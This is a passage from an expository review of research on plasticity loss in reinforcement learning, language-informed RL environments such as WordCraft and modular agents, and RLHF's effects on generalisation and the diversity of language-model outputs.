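ITER discards all of a network's features, but features from early tasks can be worth keeping. *Learning Skills Diverse in Value-Relevant Features* (Smith, Luketina and colleagues, 2022) uses them to train skills, which are policies that an agent can reuse as building blocks. An earlier method, DIAYN, trains skills without rewards by making them easy to tell apart. With DIAYN, a simulated four-legged robot can learn skills that only hold its joints at different angles and don't move it anywhere. Smith and colleagues first trained a network to predict reward on three simple navigation tasks, then compressed its features and trained skills to differ only in the compressed features. When the robot had to reach new goals with the best of its 16 skills, the average return was 0.954 out of 1, compared with 0.360 for DIAYN and 0.972 for DIAYN with position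 picked by hand as the relevant feature. The new skills also solved a task in which the robot had to visit four corners in order. But the features stay fixed after the first stage, and Smith and colleagues say the method is a poor fit for tasks that change over time.

### Later research on loss of plasticity

Researchers now treat ITER as an early remedy for loss of plasticity. *Activation by Interval-wise Dropout* (2025) explains that the term covers two problems. A network may struggle to fit new data at all, or it may fit the data but do badly on unseen examples. Igl and colleagues had found the second problem without the first.

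Juliani and Ash (2024) later supported that finding in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which trained PPO agents on a growing collection of small grid worlds. Agents that kept their weights as the collection grew did worse on new worlds than agents that were retrained from scratch each time, even though the added worlds were of the same kind as the old ones. A penalty that pulls weights back towards their starting values helped, which suggests that replacing the whole network may be unnecessary.

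The claim that the damage is permanent now looks too strong. In *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025), Lyle, Sokar and colleagues focused on the effective learning rate, the step size relative to the size of the weights. Weights tend to grow during training, so the same step changes the network less and less. They trained classifiers on 10% or 50% of CIFAR-10 before adding the rest. When they stopped the weights from growing and raised the learning rate again for the full dataset, the classifiers did as well as ones trained on all the data from the start. Igl and colleagues had kept the learning rate constant and let the weights grow, subject to a mild penalty, so the damage they found may be permanent only under that kind of training.

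The same trick is less reliable in RL. On Atari, Lyle and colleagues found that its effect varied between games and that high learning rates sometimes destabilised the agent. Raising the rate repeatedly early in training and then keeping it low worked much better. But these agents played the games they had trained on, so the experiments don't show whether the trick could match ITER on unseen levels.

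How suddenly the data change also matters. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) trained a network on a series of tasks, each with new random labels for the same handwritten digits. With sudden switches, its training accuracy fell from 100% to chance within 50 tasks. When they blended each task into the next in 50 steps, accuracy stayed nearly perfect. Gradual change also protected performance on unseen data in their other tests. These results are hard to reconcile with those of the 2020 classifiers, whose data changed gradually over 1,000 passes but which still generalised worse. One possible reason is that those classifiers began with wrong or incomplete data, while each of Liu and Mou's tasks was complete in itself. No experiment has yet separated the effect of flawed early data from that of sudden change.

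It is less clear why ITER works. Igl and colleagues took its success as evidence that changing data harm RL agents, but they also cited earlier work in which distilling a network into an identical one improved test accuracy with no change in the data. In *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, including ITER co-author Wendelin Böhmer, write that the explanation based on stable training targets "lacks a solid theoretical justification". They proved, under strict assumptions, that distilled policies generalise better if several are averaged and they are trained on more varied situations, and found the same in experiments. ITER's gains may therefore come partly from distillation itself, which makes them weaker evidence about changing data than the CIFAR-10 results.

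The cause of plasticity loss is still disputed. Maheshwari, Raisbeck and da Silva (2025), in *AltNet*, point out that none of the proposed signs, such as inactive units or growing weights, explains it in every setting. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) offers a theory with two causal mechanisms, one of which is weakening gradients. Six months later, Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, still wrote that the causes had not been clearly identified. They found that in PPO the amount of plasticity lost depends on how random the policy is.

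Fresh networks are still useful. Maheshwari and colleagues alternate between two networks. One acts while the other, recently reset, learns from the recorded experience. As in ITER, an untrained network never takes control, but here the new network learns from rewards instead of imitating a teacher. On simulated robots, this method beat ordinary resets by about 12% on a measure of performance over all of training.

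Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, found that periodic resets helped on the two harder of three robot tasks, and helped more as the robot's sensors became noisier. In the hardest settings, however, the main problem was that the agent's reward estimates diverged. Igl and colleagues had listed an agent's training on its own estimates as a source of changing data, but Bordne and Biedenkapp's result suggests that such training can ruin learning more directly.

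Remedies for lost plasticity may make forgetting worse. Raising the learning rate, for example, is meant to make features change, but *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) reports that networks whose features change more during training forget more of their earlier tasks. P&C partly avoids this conflict by using one network to learn freely and another to store the old skills.

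## Language in reinforcement learning and the effects of RLHF

Progress & Compress and ITER both pass on what an earlier network learned by trial and error. People can often learn by reading instead, and Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues argued in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (2019) that agents should do the same. RL agents needed millions or billions of interactions to learn a task and often failed at slightly different ones, although manuals, wikis and ordinary prose held much of the knowledge they lacked. The team thought learning from text had become practical because networks pre-trained on large amounts of it were now much better. The survey's acknowledgements also list an Oxford-DeepMind scholarship among Luketina's funding, a link to DeepMind separate from any internship.

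### Text as the task and text as help

The survey divides the field into two categories. In "language-conditional" RL, text is part of the task. For example, an agent instructed to "Go to the red hat" must read the sentence to know its goal. In "language-assisted" RL, the task makes sense without text, but text makes it easier to learn. An example is a tip to jump over rolling skulls and walk under bouncing ones in a platform game, which an agent could otherwise learn by dying many times.

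An older system had already shown that text could help an agent play the strategy game *Civilization II*. It read the game's manual while planning its first few moves, and learned which sentences were relevant using only the errors in its own predictions of success. But most research was on following instructions, which programs usually generated from templates. Luketina and colleagues wanted more work on text that people had written for each other, and test environments where objects behaved roughly as they do in the real world.

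In the short term, they expected pre-trained word representations to help agents with paraphrases, so that an agent trained on "fetch a stick" could also follow "grab a stick and come back". In the long term, an agent might prompt a language model with "to open the door, I need to..." and get back "turn the handle".

The long-term idea has held up well, but the survey described the language model as a component of an RL agent. In today's language-model agents, the model is the policy, and RL is one stage of its training. Feng, Wan and colleagues (2024) went further in *Natural Language Reinforcement Learning*, restating the policy, the value estimate and the rules for improving them as text for models such as GPT-4 to process. They tried this on small problems.

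### Making yogurt

A year later, Jiang, Luketina and colleagues (2020) built *WordCraft*, an environment of the kind called for in the survey. They based it on *Little Alchemy 2*, a game in which players combine items to make new ones. WordCraft has about 700 items and 3,417 valid recipes, and runs at around 8,000 steps per second, so experiments take little compute. Each task gives the agent a goal, the ingredients it needs and some distractors.

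Suppose the goal is yogurt, and the agent has a cow, a human, bacteria and a clock.

1. The agent picks the cow and the human. This is a valid recipe for milk, so milk joins the available items.
2. It picks the milk and the bacteria, which makes yogurt, and receives a reward of 1.

A low step limit stops the agent from trying every pair. The team trained agents on 80% of the recipes and tested them on the rest, so an agent that had never made yogurt would need knowledge from another source to make it.

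That source was GloVe, a set of word representations learned from ordinary text, in which words from similar contexts have similar numbers. Agents that used GloVe did much better on unseen recipes than agents with other representations, whether there was one distractor or eight. The team also tried a knowledge graph, a database of which items combine and what they make. A graph of all the recipes helped a lot, but it contained the test answers. A graph of only the training recipes sped up early learning but didn't improve the final result.

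The human baseline is too small to compare with the agents. Jiang and colleagues tested one person at each difficulty level, on 40 tasks.

WordCraft has since been used to test language models. In *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025), the agents start with four human demonstrations and collect more examples from their own attempts at 4,000 training tasks. Jiang and colleagues had trained their WordCraft agents for three million steps.

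### Swapping an agent's parts

In WordCraft, an agent must combine familiar objects in new ways. The modular agents that Luketina and colleagues presented in 2024 had to handle new combinations of their own senses, actions and instructions.

Each agent has an encoder for each kind of observation, an output module for each kind of action, and a single controller that links them in every combination. Gradient descent trains all the parts together, so the encoders learn to produce signals the controller can use, and the output modules learn to turn the controller's signals into actions. An agent with five kinds of observation and four kinds of action has 20 possible pairings but only nine encoders and output modules to train. To run a pairing it wasn't trained on, the agent connects the two relevant modules to the controller.

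The team built an environment in which they could vary observations, actions and instructions independently, and withheld some combinations from training. The agents succeeded on these combinations, even those harder than the ones in training. Adding a new kind of observation required training only the module that encoded it. However, the environment favoured a modular agent because the team had designed it to divide along the same lines as the agent's modules.

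Later work suggests that modules are not essential. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) found in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* that standard networks can learn to handle new combinations if they have more data and more weights, but noted that even the most capable models still fail at this fairly often. Others still build the structure in. *Compositional Instruction Following with Language Models and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an agent that translates instructions into combinations of policies, so it needs less experience.

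### The three stages of RLHF

In the human feedback study, the language model is itself the policy. Its input is the situation, and each action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. Kirk and colleagues followed models through the usual three stages.

1. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers.
2. In reward modelling, a second network sees pairs of answers and learns to predict which one people prefer.
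3. In the RL stage, the SFT model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and PPO, the RL algorithm that ITER also used, makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The reward for answer $y$ to input $x$ in the last stage is

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_{\text{RL}}(y|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y|x)\right)$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score. The KL term, which Progress & Compress also used, compares the current model $\pi_{\text{RL}}$ with the SFT model $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$, and $\beta$, which the team set to 0.05, controls the strength of this penalty. Without it, the model can drift too far from the SFT model and find answers that the reward model scores highly but people don't like.

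They also tested best-of-16, which draws 16 answers from the SFT model and keeps the one with the highest reward score. This method uses the reward model without RL, so it helps separate the effects of the two.

The main experiments used LLaMA, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. For summarisation, the models trained on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries and 64,000 human comparisons. For instruction following, the team used existing models from AlpacaFarm, a public framework for research on human feedback. Luketina therefore helped with the evaluations in the instruction-following half of the study. The main diversity results come from the summarisation half.

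### Better answers to unfamiliar inputs

The models trained on Reddit posts were then tested on summarising news articles. GPT-4 compared each summary with a reference summary and picked the better one. Best-of-16 won most often, followed by RLHF and then SFT, on both posts and news. All three did worse on news by similar amounts, so RLHF's lead over SFT stayed about the same. The reward model's accuracy fell only slightly, from 75.8% on posts to 71.6% on news.

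The two shifted tests for instruction following were AlpacaEval, a mix of public instruction sets, and Sequential Instructions, which the team generated. Each request in Sequential Instructions has several linked steps, such as summarising the Cold War, explaining its outcome and discussing its significance. RLHF beat both SFT and best-of-16 on every instruction test. On AlpacaEval, the performance of all three methods against the reference answers dropped by about the same amount, but RLHF's win rate in direct comparisons with SFT rose by about 3.5 percentage points. On Sequential Instructions, RLHF's performance dropped much less than SFT's.

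There is good evidence that RLHF generalises better in the sense that it produces better answers on unfamiliar inputs. The evidence for the stronger claim, that its performance drops less when the inputs change, comes mostly from one test set.

The result also depends on GPT-4's judgement. As a check, two people rated summaries for 25 inputs from each summarisation test set. On the news articles, GPT-4 preferred the RLHF summary to the reference 24% of the time and the SFT summary 8% of the time, while the human raters preferred each to the reference 30% of the time. People and GPT-4 agreed on 69–74% of comparisons, which Kirk and colleagues considered good. The sample is far too small to overturn the main result, but it provides no human evidence that RLHF was better than SFT on news.

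Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) gave partial theoretical support for this in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*. They proved that under certain conditions, including a linear reward model, the generalisation error shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ training examples, so four times the data halves the bound on the error. Such results normally concern new examples of the same kind as the training data, so they don't explain success on a different kind of input.

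The reward model may matter more than the RL. The training report *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) says that RLHF often became unstable or collapsed on prompts unlike those the reward model was trained on. Leaving mathematics prompts in this stage lowered the score on a mathematics benchmark by 2%. Larger reward models were more resilient. Kirk and colleagues' reward model transferred well to news, and their results might have been worse if it had not.

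### Less varied answers

Kirk and colleagues measured both how much a model's answers to the same input differ (*per-input* diversity) and how much its answers to different inputs differ (*across-input* diversity). A model that always gives the same summary of a given post, but a different summary for each post, has low per-input and high across-input diversity.

They drew $K = 16$ answers for each of $N = 500$ inputs. If $O_i$ is the set of answers to input $i$, $O_i[1]$ is the first of them, and $D$ is some measure of variety, then

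$$\text{PerInput} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D(O_i), \qquad \text{AcrossInput} = D\left(\{O_1[1], \dots, O_N[1]\}\right)$$

They used three versions of $D$. The first counts distinct sequences of one to five words, with a correction for length. The second converts each answer into a vector that represents its meaning and takes 1 minus the average similarity between vectors. The third uses another model to look for logical relations between sentences, and gives a higher score when sentences contradict each other and a lower one when one implies another.

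The team repeated the summarisation experiments with OPT, an older family of models, at five sizes. These are the scores for the largest, with 6.7 billion parameters:

| Measure | Per input, SFT | Per input, RLHF | Across inputs, SFT | Across inputs, RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sequences | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Meaning | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Logic | 0.06 | −1.54 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

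RLHF models of all five sizes wrote nearly the same summary each time they were given the same post. LLaMA's per-input diversity was also much lower after RLHF on the first two measures, but not on the third.

The result for diversity across inputs is much weaker. Kirk and colleagues found a small drop for LLaMA and called it the first rigorous demonstration that RLHF causes "mode collapse" across inputs, meaning that a model writes in one style whatever the request. In the OPT experiments, the drop was large for the smallest model (0.69 against 0.86 for word sequences), but there was no drop at 6.7 billion parameters.

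Early tests on the instruction models showed no meaningful difference in diversity. The team suspected that their measures, which suit outputs of about a sentence, were at fault, and noted that RLHF models tend to write longer answers. The explanation is reasonable, but it leaves the study with direct evidence of lost diversity only for short summaries.

### What causes the loss

When Kirk and colleagues strengthened the KL penalty, performance fell, as expected, but so did per-input diversity. A stronger penalty should have preserved diversity, because it keeps the model closer to the SFT model, which is diverse.

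*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) puts much of the blame on the usual training objective, penalty included. When people choose between two answers, and a share $p(y)$ of them prefer answer $y$, the ideal policy under that objective is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, p(y)^{1/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before RL. Suppose that model gives two answers equally often, and 60% of people prefer the first. With $\beta = 0.05$ the exponent is 20, so the trained model gives the first answer $(0.6/0.4)^{20} \approx 3{,}300$ times as often as the second. A modest majority has become near-unanimity. Only at $\beta = 1$ would the model reproduce the 60–40 split.

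*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) defends the penalty because diversity falls continuously during training without it. A reasonably capable model trained with the penalty keeps some of its diversity, but its training accuracy is lower. The two accounts are compatible if the penalty slows the collapse but is usually too weak to prevent it. Neither explains the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, since both imply that a stronger penalty should help. A speculative explanation is that those training runs ended some way from the theoretical optimum.

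The loss of diversity may not require RL. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model or an RL loop, and in theory it has the same optimal policy as RLHF. According to the literature review in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), Peeperkorn and colleagues found the steepest drop in diversity at the DPO stage, and Yun and colleagues found that even chat templates, the fixed formatting around a conversation, reduce diversity. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* reports that supervised and reward-based tuning affect diversity differently, depending on whether one measures the model's next-token predictions or its finished answers.

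Models can also lose variety in their answers when they are trained without human preferences. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) examines RL on problems with checkable answers, where variety is easy to measure by counting different final answers. As a model settles on its answers to problems it has solved, its answers to unsolved problems also become less varied, although those are the problems where trying other answers would help most. This fits the idea that models train for too long on what they can already do, which is how *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) approaches the problem.

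Part of the loss of diversity may come from how researchers measure it. The measures in the 2023 study count any difference between answers, including differences between bad ones. If an SFT model writes 16 different summaries, three of them good, and an RLHF model writes 16 good summaries in five versions, the SFT model is more diverse by these measures, but the RLHF model offers more good summaries to choose from. The 2026 review cites a similar result from Shypula and colleagues, who found that preference-tuned models have more diversity among their high-quality outputs. The loss may therefore matter less to an ordinary user, though this hardly makes up for a score as low as 0.07 for word sequences.

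### Keeping quality and variety

Kirk and colleagues suspected that some trade-off is unavoidable but that existing methods were doing worse than they had to. Later results support the second point. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds a reward for novelty. On a general benchmark outside the training data, all three models trained this way gave more varied answers than ordinary RLHF models and got higher scores from GPT-4. For two of the three, the reward model's scores were about the same under both methods, so their answers became more varied with little loss even on the measure that training was meant to maximise.

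Other proposals change the penalty or choose training pairs with diversity in mind. Jack Lanchantin, one of Luketina's co-authors on the modular agents, led work on a 2025 method that chooses pairs this way. The 2026 review cites evidence that raising the sampling temperature, a simple change that makes a model's choices more random, cannot recover the diversity that training has removed. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) also addresses the problem, using RL conditioned on different modes of answering.

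### Consequences for alignment and testing

If alignment means fitting a model to human values, the 60–40 example is a problem because the preferences of the 40% almost disappear from the model's answers. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* treats this as a failure to represent people's differing preferences. It also links this sharpening to the overconfidence of RLHF and DPO models, which tend to assign high probability to their answers whether or not they are correct.

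Testers often use one language model to write attacks on another, and an attacking model that repeats one idea will miss weaknesses. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggested that SFT models may be preferable for writing attacks, writing stories, and any method that generates many answers and keeps the best. Kirk now publishes from AISI, which does this kind of testing.

Collapse can also help testers, because a benchmark score means much less if the model was already trained on the questions. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) detects which problems were in the training data by checking for the convergence that a model's reasoning shows on problems seen during RL.
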